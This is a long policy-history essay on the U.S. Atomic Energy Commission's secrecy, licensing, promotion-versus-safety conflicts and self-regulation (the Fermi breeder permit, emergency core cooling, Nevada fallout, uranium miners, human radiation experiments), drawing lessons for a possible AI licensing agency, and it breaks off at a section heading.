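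If Mark and Scher are right, Congress would be on much firmer legal ground requiring a license before a developer trains or releases a model than keeping AI research secret. They argue that if courts treated licensing as a restraint on speech at all, they would probably accept it as long as the agency had clear standards and decided promptly, developers had access to the courts, and the government had to justify any refusal. They also think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces.

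*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the Atomic Energy Act might already apply to AI models. An advanced model might work out Restricted Data about nuclear weapons from public sources, even if nobody had designed it to. The Department of Energy could issue rules declaring that models that fail certain safety tests are likely to have this ability. Their developers would then need the kind of permit already required for access to Restricted Data, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who went ahead without one.

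The Institute for Law & AI considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the government would use the Act this way. Developers could challenge the permits as a prior restraint, and officials might struggle to prove in advance that a company had reason to believe its model would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign state. Because the theory depends on what a model might reveal about nuclear weapons, it would also give the department little basis for judging whether the model could safely train a successor.

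A new statute with its own definition would face the problem that McMahon's drafters could not solve, because basic research and dangerous technique overlap in AI too. A law that made every new training method secret from birth would cover a graduate student's idea before any official had looked at it. Clearances would also be awkward, because the 1946 Act made the Commission judge the loyalty and associations of individual people, while in self-improving AI a model would often produce the secret.

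Enforcement would also be harder. Mark and Scher point out that anyone can share AI research, or begin developing AI, on a personal computer. They cite Jack Teixeira, a guardsman whose leaked military secrets circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence may reveal more secrets, and cases involving Restricted Data are especially rare.

### Dangerous methods and outside critics

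Secrecy may have worked in an example from nuclear history that began before any law required it. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a report showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more nuclei. German scientists got the measurement wrong, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks their program might have been significantly different if they had seen the American result.

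Because the government's uranium committee had declined to set up controls, scientists restricted the publication of fission research themselves. From June 1940, a group led by the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed papers on fission before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers and promised to publish them later under their original dates, so that their authors would still get credit. AI companies could similarly limit who sees a dangerous training method, without a law that made whole subjects secret.

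The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. Mark and Scher suggest that it may have helped keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and other private groups, but the difficulty of obtaining fissionable material explains at least as well why these groups have none. Similarly, knowing about graphite would not have given Germany the industrial plants it lacked. If training an advanced AI model still requires enormous data centers, published methods will be of limited use to people without one. Mark and Scher expect progress in algorithms to let people develop AI on more ordinary hardware. Secrecy about methods would then matter more, but it would also be harder to maintain, because many more people could discover the same methods.

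The main objection to secrecy, which the Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners raised in 1945, is that it protects the agency from its critics. Warren addressed this objection in the Progressive case, where he could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. His argument is persuasive for bomb designs, since people can oppose a weapon without knowing how to build it, but much less so for safety approvals. Whether an AI training project is safe depends on technical details, such as how the developer tested the current model, what the tests found and how much of its successor's training the model would control. Outsiders who cannot see these details have to trust the agency's judgment. The Commission gave the public reason for distrust when it withheld a 1956 letter from its own advisers questioning the safety of a planned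 reactor, and when it concealed information about radioactive fallout.

Secrecy can also hide dangers from the people closest to them. During the war, the Army told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. According to Quist, this policy allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at one of the Oak Ridge plants.

Outsiders with security clearances could review an agency's secret evidence, as the General Advisory Committee did for the Commission. The Oppenheimer case suggests that a different body should decide who gets a clearance, because the agency could otherwise revoke the clearance of a reviewer who embarrassed it.

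In 1980 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a much narrower secrecy power, allowing it to withhold unclassified details of how power companies protect their plants and nuclear material from theft and sabotage. An early version would have covered anything whose release "could have" a significant harmful effect. Legislators worried that this would let the agency withhold information without showing even the slightest probability of harm, so they required that the harm be reasonably expected. An AI law could follow this model by protecting security measures and specific dangerous methods, while requiring the agency to publish its test results and its reasons for each decision.

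Some cases would remain difficult even then, because the dangerous method might itself be the reason for refusing a project. The Federation of American Scientists, which did not want The Progressive to publish, foresaw this problem in 1979 when it told the court that a technology such as genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish and also raise questions that the public urgently needed to discuss.

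## Promoting and regulating in one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Commission both to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to protect the public from the hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties and the Commission's weapons work "proved to be incompatible" when one agency carried them all out. Two disputes, over a breeder reactor near Detroit and over the emergency cooling systems of large power stations, mostly support this conclusion. In both disputes, however, there were also things that neither the Commission's experts nor anyone else knew.

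### A duty to regulate lightly

Congress favored promotion even in the licensing rules. The Act provided a commercial license for types of reactor that had reached "practical value", which the Commission and the Joint Committee took to mean that they could compete on cost with other sources of energy. No reactor could do that in the 1950s, so even full-sized power stations received licenses under section 104, which covered medicine, research and demonstration projects. Congress told the Commission to regulate section 104 reactors as little as public health and safety allowed (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984).

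The Commission also subsidized some of the companies it licensed. Under its Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which began in January 1955, it waived fuel charges for seven years, used its own laboratories to do free research for companies, and paid for some of the research they did themselves.

Willard Libby, a chemist and one of the five commissioners, warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Utilities were hesitant, and he and his colleagues thought that costly or rigid rules would drive them away. They considered safety compatible with promoting nuclear power, because a serious accident could destroy the industry or set it back by years. Promotion therefore gave the Commission a reason to prevent accidents, but less reason to delay a project over a hazard that its officials thought very unlikely.

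The rules for guarding fissionable material followed this approach. The staff's first draft required companies to keep double-entry accounts, measure every shipment and take regular inventories. The commissioners found this too exacting, and the next draft dropped all of it. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, said companies would protect the material because it was "more valuable than gold", and could keep their records "on the back of an envelope". Lewis Strauss, by then the chairman, objected that an enemy could secretly collect enough for a weapon and would not care about breaking American law. Kenneth Nichols, the general manager, replied that detailed rules would interfere with private business, and the commissioners adopted the draft. But a company stood to lose only the price of any stolen material, which was far less than the harm a bomb made from it could do.

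The Commission also opposed licensing the people who operated reactors and accepted the requirement only because members of the Joint Committee insisted. In 1955, Strauss still wanted to ask Congress to drop it. Price talked him out of this, partly because the requirement would at first apply to only four people, the operators of the North Carolina State reactor.

### Two steps and "reasonable assurance"

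A company needed a construction permit before it could build a reactor and an operating license before it could load fuel, usually several years later. Most early designs were experimental, and companies could not answer every safety question in advance, so the Commission allowed itself to issue a conditional permit on an incomplete application. To do so, it needed "reasonable assurance" that the company could build the reactor at the chosen site without undue risk to the public and would supply the missing information later. Kenneth Fields, who followed Nichols as general manager, expected in 1956 that every demonstration power reactor would need a conditional permit.

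The Commission had few definite standards for what counted as reasonable assurance. C. Rogers McCullough chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who reviewed applications. He told the Joint Committee that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

Price's staff met privately with a company's engineers, often many times, before the company applied. His hazards branch then studied the company's safety report. The branch started with two technical specialists and two secretaries, and had 14 professionals within a year. The safeguards committee did its own review, and the commissioners decided by majority vote after receiving both opinions.

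In practice, promotion and regulation overlapped. Price's division also helped companies enter the industry. It had no laboratory of its own, and the division that developed new reactors ran the safety research. In late summer 1956, McCullough took leave from the chemical company Monsanto to become Price's deputy for hazards evaluation. He continued to chair the safeguards committee, so he led the independent review of his own staff's work. Some committee members were uneasy about this.

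Outsiders could do little before the Commission decided. It kept the staff's analysis and the committee's reports confidential and held its meetings in private. Its rules allowed it to announce a permit in advance and invite objections, but it didn't do this for its first three power reactors. Opponents instead had 30 days after it issued the permit to request a hearing.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company later named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was to be a fast breeder, which turns uranium-238 into plutonium at least as quickly as it uses up its own fuel. It would have no moderator to slow its neutrons, and liquid sodium would carry away the heat. Sodium carries heat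 very well, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

The company planned to generate 100 megawatts of electricity. EBR-I, the Commission's experimental breeder in Idaho, had produced less than two, and part of its core had melted on November 29, 1955. Scientists were deliberately running it with little coolant when an operator used the slow shutdown method instead of the fast one. The event took about two seconds. In a stable reactor the chain reaction weakens as the core gets hotter, but in EBR-I it could grow stronger. Investigators later concluded that this happened because the heat bent the fuel rods.

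The safeguards committee discussed the Fermi reactor on June 3, 1956, and McCullough sent Fields its opinion three days later. The committee found "insufficient information" to be sure that the company could operate the reactor at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public, though it knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe there. It wanted proof that the fault in EBR-I could not occur in the new design, and better evidence that the containment building would hold if the core melted. It could not say whether researchers would have the answers by the time the company wanted to start the reactor.

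Members differed over how likely further experiments were to settle these questions. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on breeders, put his confidence at about 95 percent and said that some colleagues' was as low as 50. Even Brooks worried that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, many of them in details that look trivial, and that people build prototypes to find them. The Commission was planning a larger experimental breeder, EBR-II, but did not expect to run it until 1959.

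On June 28 Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, accused private companies of making little progress with nuclear power. Strauss answered publicly that the Fermi company would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend the ceremony, although his agency had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the safeguards committee's conclusions to Cannon's subcommittee. Murray was arguing for more research money, but he was also worried about safety and took the matter to Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee.

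Anderson asked for the letter. The other commissioners thought that advisers would be less frank if their advice became public, so they offered him the letter only if his committee would keep it "administratively confidential". Anderson refused, and the Commission also turned down a request from the governor of Michigan. Price had given the company a copy in mid-June, which made the Commission's concern about frank advice less convincing. The Commission released the letter in October and said that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

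In July the company promised to carry out many of the tests the safeguards committee wanted. Price's staff agreed that nobody could yet be sure the reactor would be safe at Lagoona Beach. But they expected to solve the problems before the company needed an operating license, and recommended a conditional permit. The commissioners approved it three to one in early August. Harold Vance, a former car company executive, said they were acting before they had satisfied themselves about safety, which they "ordinarily would not do". But he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and that waiting could delay "a very important program". Murray voted no after McCullough told him that the committee's views had not changed. His colleagues declined to mention the split vote in the press release.

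McCullough himself didn't think the Commission had gone against its advisory committee, because it had tied the project to the experiments the committee wanted. Brooks had written that the committee should take the most cautious view and let the commissioners weigh the risk against the project's national importance. But the commissioners were poorly placed to weigh the two fairly. They had chosen the project for their own demonstration program and were negotiating to subsidize it, and their chairman had already told Congress that construction was about to begin.

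On August 31 three unions, including the United Automobile Workers, asked the Commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. The unions had many members around Detroit and Toledo. They also had political motives, because they wanted the government to build more reactors itself and a presidential election was approaching. This was the first such challenge the Commission had received. The commissioners granted the hearing but left the permit in force, and they kept the power to rule on their own earlier decision.

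The hearing ran from January to August 1957. Four members of the safeguards committee testified that they still agreed with the June letter, although research had since advanced. Hans Bethe, a consultant on the project, said that tests at low power would give safe warning of any instability. Manson Benedict, a chemical engineer on the committee, accepted this method but wanted to know the cause of the fault in EBR-I before anyone tried the tests on the new reactor.

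The unions had difficulty finding their own experts. In December Price had told the Commission's employees not to testify voluntarily except on its behalf. He had also warned its consultants that testifying could break conflict-of-interest laws. Fields later narrowed the warning, but no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. During the hearing, the Commission announced a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research, advice and training over three years. Benjamin Sigal, a lawyer for the unions, called the agency's two roles "an invitation to schizophrenia". The Joint Committee then recommended against funding the contract and proposed spending $1.5 million on breeder research in the Commission's own laboratories.

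The Commission upheld the permit in 1959, and a federal appeals court set it aside the next year. In June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission, seven to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Commission could wait until the operating license to make a definitive finding on safety, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that an agency would find it hard to refuse a license once a company had spent millions, because it would not want to be responsible for a "white elephant". The same problem could arise with AI if an agency let a developer train a model on condition that it settle the safety questions before using it. By then the developer would have paid for the training, and the model would already exist.

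The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The metal came from a liner that the designers had added as a safety measure. The safeguards committee had not named this danger in 1956, but it was the kind of seemingly trivial detail that Brooks had wanted a prototype to reveal. The reactor was running at a small fraction of full power at the time, so the accident is weak evidence of whether the plant could have contained a worse one. It restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

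### The Price-Anderson Act

Power companies did not want to run reactors without insurance against a major accident. By 1956 private insurers had formed pools that could offer about $60 million for each reactor. They had never offered any other industry more than $15 million, but $60 million still seemed too little for the worst case. Consolidated Edison said it would build its plant at Indian Point, near New York City, but would not load the fuel until the insurance question was settled. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant it was building at Dresden, Illinois. The Commission asked Congress to have the government cover any damage above the private insurance.

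To decide how much cover to provide, Congress needed an estimate of the damage an accident could do. In May 1956 Libby told the Joint Committee that the worst accident at a 100,000-kilowatt reactor could cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. But he was measuring the reactor's size in kilowatts of heat, and a reactor needed about four of those to make one kilowatt of electricity. The Dresden plant was to produce 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, so it would be about eight times as large as the reactor in his example. In June Fields sent corrected figures, with an upper estimate of $900 million for a plant of Dresden's size.

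The Commission argued that no particular limit had a sound basis and asked for unlimited cover. Anderson, a former insurance executive, wanted a ceiling so that Congress would not be committing to an unlimited sum. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Anderson kept this figure even after seeing Fields's estimates.

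In March 1957 the Commission published a study of reactor accidents by its Brookhaven laboratory, known as WASH-740. The worst accident it considered would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Its experts thought such an accident extremely unlikely. That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million from private insurers. The act capped the companies' liability at the combined $560 million, less than a tenth of the property damage in the worst case, although Congress could vote more money for the victims.

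Representative Chet Holifield of California had objected to the bill in 1956. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk, and he feared that companies would be less careful if the government covered it. But without the Act, a power company would probably have gone bankrupt before it had paid for a major accident, and victims would have received less. Walker and Wellock consider the law a safety measure in effect, because it protected victims, but say its purpose was largely to promote the industry.

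Anderson used the bill to respond to the Fermi case. He added clauses that gave the safeguards committee a basis in law, made its reports on license applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission opposed all three but accepted them to avoid putting the insurance at risk.

### Emergency core cooling

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering larger reactors, many of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, when experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. After a reactor shuts down, the radioactive material in its fuel keeps giving off heat. If a main pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, this heat could melt the core. The Commission's experts had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of the Oak Ridge laboratory reported that nobody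 could be certain it would. Public safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps fresh water into the reactor after a break.

The Commission had never tested such a system in a working reactor. It was building a reactor called LOFT in Idaho for this purpose and planned to start its first nuclear tests in May 1971. By early 1970 it did not expect to reach the last of these experiments until late 1974. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) attributes the delays to the contractor, which managed the project badly, and to the Commission, which changed the purpose of the tests in 1967 and later insisted on stricter building standards.

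Money was also short. The Commission's annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The White House budget office was holding down the total and asked why the Commission needed more safety research on reactors it was already licensing as safe. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, protected the breeder program, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee considered most important. Safety research on breeders still received only $7 million in fiscal year 1970.

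In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model represented a commercial reactor poorly. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. The researchers had not predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations behind every emergency cooling system then in use, although the tests did not prove that a full-sized system would fail.

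Researchers at Oak Ridge had meanwhile been testing the metal tubes, or cladding, that hold the fuel. If the tubes shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water could not cool. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. The Oak Ridge researchers found that the tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950. They also found that the tubes could swell by more than 100 percent, which might block the flow of water. Industry tests had put the limit at 60 percent.

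Price gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer who had once chaired the safeguards committee. Hanauer learned that the contractor had taken the test model apart to build a better one and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs. The Commission kept the test results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, until two of its members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The Washington Post published the story on May 26, 1971.

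On June 19, before Hanauer's group had finished, the Commission announced interim criteria. After a loss of coolant, the cladding could not get hotter than 2,300 degrees, and no more than 1 percent of it could react with water or steam. Designers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing its coolant would miss the core. To comply, some plants would have to reduce their power by 2 to 8 percent, which the industry strongly opposed.

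But the Commission was also in a hurry for reasons unrelated to cooling. It had more than 50 applications under review. The Joint Committee had complained about delays and was about to hold hearings on the Commission's licensing process. President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder as the country's best hope for clean energy. Walker concludes that the Commission issued the criteria so quickly "primarily for political reasons", since it could otherwise have waited for more data.

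Some of the Commission's own experts were not satisfied. Members of Hanauer's group argued that the computer programs for predicting an accident were unproven. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the Commission that his staff doubted the 2,300-degree limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside critics, called for a halt to new operating licenses. That summer a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Commission was neglecting its duties under environmental law. In December the board considering a license for the second Indian Point reactor said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant one.

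The Commission sought to settle the question in one national hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. It took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Opponents cross-examined researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho, who repeated their doubts under oath. The Commission moved toward the dissenters' position only after their objections had become public. Its final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and limited steam oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. It also required companies to assume 20 percent more leftover heat than the industry's standard predicted.

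LOFT did not run its first nuclear test of a loss of coolant until December 1978. Walker thinks critics exaggerated the danger and points out that engineers eventually resolved the main questions. In his view, the Commission turned a serious but solvable technical problem into "a public relations disaster" by hiding the results and then rushing out its rules.

### How promotion affected safety decisions

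All of this could have happened without anyone being dishonest. The Commission's officials believed nuclear power was valuable and its problems solvable, and the agency's work gave them several reasons to act on that belief before they had the evidence.

The Commission's regulatory staff were nearly always short of time. In 1956 Congress wanted the Commission to show progress, and by the late 1960s utilities were waiting for permits. Between 1965 and 1970 the Commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about half. The average construction permit took a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Such delays would draw complaints at any licensing agency, but they also set back the Commission's own program to promote nuclear power.

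Safety research had to compete with the breeder for money inside the same agency. The regulatory staff could ask for experiments but could not order or pay for them. Price's staff and the safeguards committee both wanted to know whether engineers could design a reactor to withstand a melted core if the emergency cooling failed. Shaw's division ignored the staff's appeals for such a study. A separate regulator with its own research budget could have paid for one, although the White House might have cut that budget too.

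The Commission also employed or funded many of the people who knew enough to criticize it. Mazuzan and Walker write that few experts were willing to risk their careers by testifying for the unions in 1957. Splitting the agency would not have solved this problem immediately. The Joint Committee's staff considered a separate regulator after the Fermi permit and advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit.

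Judgment under uncertainty was probably the most important problem, because officials applying the "reasonable assurance" test had to predict what future research would find. The officials who made that prediction for the Fermi reactor also wanted it built. Walker and Wellock observe that officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would be answered than that companies would build reactors. The Commission could see whether companies were building reactors, but a risk it had underestimated might not show for years.

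The same historians insist that the staff took safety seriously. They say the early regulations reflected careful use of the best information available, and that the Commission never promised there would be no accidents. The staff judged emergency cooling systems by assuming that the largest pipe had broken completely, and they resisted industry pressure to put large reactors in cities. These historians wrote their books for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the old agency's successor, so they had some reason to treat the old agency kindly. But they say they had full access to the records and complete independence, and their accounts of the Fermi and cooling disputes are unflattering.

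Their point about scarce knowledge is strong. A separate regulator in 1956 would have had no breeder prototype to study either, and its experts would probably have disagreed as Brooks and his colleagues did. But the regulator could have waited for results from EBR-II without delaying a program of its own. It might also have waited too long, as Libby feared, because nobody would have blamed it for a power station that was never built.

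## When the Commission judged its own work

The companies behind the Fermi reactor had to apply for a permit, but the Commission did not apply to anyone for its own bomb plants, laboratories and weapons tests. Under this self-regulation, the agency judged the safety of work it owned or carried out itself. Congress could have ended the dual mandate by giving someone else the job of promoting nuclear power, but the Commission would still have inspected its own factories.

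An agency with a dual mandate may be too lenient with an applicant, but other people can still contest its decision. Unlike the unions in Detroit, people who lived near a weapons test had no permit to challenge.

### Work that needed no license

The 1954 Act created a licensing system but exempted the Commission's own program from it. *Exclusions from license requirement*, in the U.S. Code (2018), lets the Commission's contractors process nuclear material, or build or run a facility, on the Commission's account without a license. *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also exempts certain military reactors.

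The exemption depended on whom the work was for. General Electric needed no license to run the Commission's plutonium reactors at Hanford, but a power company that bought a reactor from General Electric needed one. Walker writes that the Commission had about 7,200 employees in 1969 and its contractors had about 125,000, and that weapons work and promotion took up most of the agency's attention and resources.

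Weapons tests needed one outside approval, the President's express consent, which the 1946 Act required at least once a year. But Congress let the Commission decide what arrangements were necessary to protect health, including that of people living near the tests.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Commission exploded more than 100 nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada, in eight series. The explosions produced fallout, radioactive debris that drifts to the ground. For each test the Commission adopted one plan to protect the public and another to inform it, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit described in *Allen v. United States* (1987). A test manager ran each series and could postpone an explosion because of the weather. The officers responsible for radiation safety and public information, whose job was to warn the neighbors, reported to this manager,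 who was responsible for setting off the bombs.

In January 1951 the Commission distributed a handbill near the site telling residents that health authorities expected no danger outside the test range. Three years later, a committee that studied the site for the Commission was moderately critical of its efforts to inform and warn people.

Sheep ranchers were among the first to take the government to court. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah and Nevada after the 1953 tests. The Commission was suspected of causing the deaths and was also a main source of evidence about them, and it denied that fallout was responsible. In 1956 Judge Sherman Christensen ruled against the ranchers in Bulloch v. United States. In 1982 he ordered a new trial after concluding that government officials had deceived his court, but the Tenth Circuit overturned the order.

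In the larger case, *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 plaintiffs blamed fallout for about 500 human deaths and injuries. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah tried 24 representative claims. On May 10, 1984, he decided nine for the plaintiffs and 14 for the government, leaving one open. He found that the Commission had monitored communities at random instead of following individual residents, and had given radiation badges to only some residents. It had also chosen not to test milk, "in order to avoid arousing public concern". Cows that graze on contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine to children through their milk.

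The Tenth Circuit reversed the nine awards in April 1987. Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence, but it protects decisions that Congress left to an official's discretion, even if the official abused that discretion. The judges found no instance of test staff ignoring a specific procedure the Commission required. They wrote that the plaintiffs' whole case was that the government could have made better plans, which was "probably correct" but not enough. Judge Monroe McKay accepted the result but complained that the king could still do no wrong. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988 (*Roberts v. United States*, D. Nev. 1989).

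Self-regulation made it harder to hold the government liable afterward. The Commission had written the only detailed safety rules for the tests, and its staff could follow them and still leave people poorly protected. If an outside regulator had set binding requirements, the plaintiffs might have been able to show that the Commission broke them.

The number of people harmed by the fallout is uncertain. Jenkins found that it had caused cancer in the plaintiffs who won, and the appeals court did not rule on that question. A later expert review of the government's compensation program concluded that fallout was unlikely to have been a substantial cause of cancer in most cases, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education*.

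### The uranium miners

The evidence of harm is much stronger for uranium miners. Uranium gives off radon, a radioactive gas that collects in underground mines. Radon decays into solid particles, called radon daughters, that lodge in the lungs. In 1879 two researchers reported that about 75 percent of miners in the ore mountains on the German-Czech border died of lung cancer. By 1932 both Germany and Czechoslovakia recognized the disease as occupational and compensated miners for it.

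*The Uranium Miners*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, reports that American officials knew this before the US uranium boom began in 1948. President Clinton appointed the committee, a panel of 14 private citizens, in 1994 to investigate Cold War radiation research. A 1941 standard already limited radon in factories, laboratories and offices to 10 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per liter of air. When the US Public Health Service measured radon in 48 uranium mines, the median level was 3,100 picocuries per liter.

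In 1948 Merril Eisenbud, a safety specialist in the Commission's New York office, recommended writing health requirements into its contracts with mine operators. Headquarters replied that the Atomic Energy Act gave it no authority over safety in the mines. This claim had a basis, because Congress had given the Commission power over ore only after its removal "from its place of deposit in nature".

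But the same office was already enforcing exposure limits at plants that processed beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, although the Commission's authority there was also doubtful. In both cases the government was the only or main buyer. The committee thought the essential difference was that beryllium made people ill quickly and the newspapers noticed, while lung cancer took ten years or more to appear. When the New York office insisted on controlling radon too, the Commission moved uranium buying to Washington. According to Eisenbud, the office's director and many of its employees quit over the move.

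In 1951 two scientists, one of them from the New York office, showed that radon daughters stay in the lung. Their finding raised the estimated dose to miners 76-fold, enough to explain the European cancers. Public Health Service researchers were by then studying the American miners, but they had promised the owners of private mines not to alarm the men in order to get access. The first written warning the committee could find was a 1959 pamphlet that mentioned lung cancer but not the size of the risk.

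Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute tried to discuss the European deaths in public. He reported that in 1952 his director ordered him, at the request of the Commission's head of biology and medicine, to leave them out of a talk to Colorado doctors. He declined to give the talk. According to Hueper, the Commission official then asked for his dismissal.

At a closed meeting in January 1956, a Commission doctor said the plan was to "sit tight" and let the states act. Eisenbud answered that the industry existed only because the government wanted uranium, so the Commission should raise its price if that price did not cover ventilation. The Commission left privately owned mines to the states, but in 1959 it finally had inspectors check the mines it leased to private operators, where its authority was clear, and closed sections until the operators fixed them. Radon levels in the leased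 mines fell dramatically within ten months.

By the end of 1962, lung cancer had killed 11 of the 768 uranium miners in the study who had worked underground for at least five years, ten times the expected number. By 1990, it had killed 410 of about 4,100 miners, when about 75 deaths would have been expected. According to the WISE Uranium Project's *Health Hazards for Uranium Mine and Mill Workers*, a 2023 study of pooled data on uranium miners confirmed that their lung cancer deaths rose in proportion to radon exposure.

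Other agencies shared the blame. State governments had the main legal responsibility for mine safety, and Colorado's deputy commissioner of mines said in 1960 that "our business is to keep the mines open". The Labor Department probably had the power to act under a 1936 law on government contracts but did not use it until 1967. The committee concluded that divided responsibility made it easy for agencies to pass the problem to one another. An AI law that gave several bodies partial authority could have the same weakness.

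The Labor Department's eventual action shows how an agency's other duties can affect its view of safety. In May 1967 Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz announced a limit less than a third of the one the Commission supported for the time being. Walker points out that the Commission, unlike Wirtz, had to worry about the uranium supply and the growth of nuclear power. But the Commission also had technical objections. Nobody could reliably measure such low exposures, and the Public Health Service soon withdrew the calculations behind Wirtz's figure. In July the agencies compromised on the Commission's limit, with a review after a year.

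The miners lost in court for the same reason as the people downwind of the tests. A judge dismissed their case in 1984, although he wrote that their situation "cries for redress". An appeals court affirmed the ruling in *Begay v. United States*. Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which offered $100,000 to miners with lung cancer or certain other lung diseases who could document enough exposure. The act also covered people downwind. By June 2019 the program had paid more than $2.3 billion to over 35,000 claimants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2019). The law expired in 2024, and Congress renewed and widened it on July 3, 2025, as the WISE Uranium Project reports in *Compensation of Navajo Uranium Miners*.

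### Experiments on people

The same presidential committee identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people that the Commission and other federal agencies sponsored between 1944 and 1974. According to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, it found only fragmentary records for most of them. Most of the experiments traced small amounts of radioactive material through people's bodies and probably did no physical harm. The worst of these tracer studies gave radioactive iodine to children. In *Findings 1-7*, the committee estimated that such studies had exposed about 500 people to more than minimal risk and could be expected to cause 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer among them.

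Doctors in the wartime bomb program began injecting hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it, with no expectation that the patients would benefit. The Commission inherited the results in January 1947, just after an official had recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. In February, a declassification officer warned that releasing it could lead to a "devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. The committee's account, *The AEC's Reaction*, concludes that the Commission kept the report secret for these reasons and not to protect national security. A fuller report on the injections remained unavailable to the public until 1971, even though plutonium safety procedures relied on its data.

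The Commission made this a general policy in another memo from 1947. It told officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits, according to the Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

The Commission did write good rules for new experiments. In April and November 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that patients stand to benefit and give their consent, in writing if the substance might be harmful. The committee found little evidence that the Commission told researchers about these rules. The Commission could have made the rules a condition of its research contracts, but there is no sign that it did.

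The Commission controlled physical risk better. From 1947, any private institution that wanted the Commission's radioisotopes for use in people had to have a local committee of experts review the risk, and a Commission subcommittee then reviewed it again. By 1949 the Commission's own laboratories had to follow the same procedure. Researchers widely complied, and the presidential committee credits the government with considerable success in limiting risk. An agency can evidently set up a serious safety review of its own work, but here the safety reviewers did not enforce the consent rules, and the Commission had its own reasons to keep past violations secret.

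The government also secretly and deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times, usually to test equipment or weapons or to see how radiation spread. Some details came out only while the committee was at work. AIP's FYI's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the physical harm from this radiation was probably smaller than the damage done by the initial secrecy and later dishonesty. Congressional staff had published their own inquiry, the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), but even that came 11 years after the Commission closed.

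### Gofman and Tamplin

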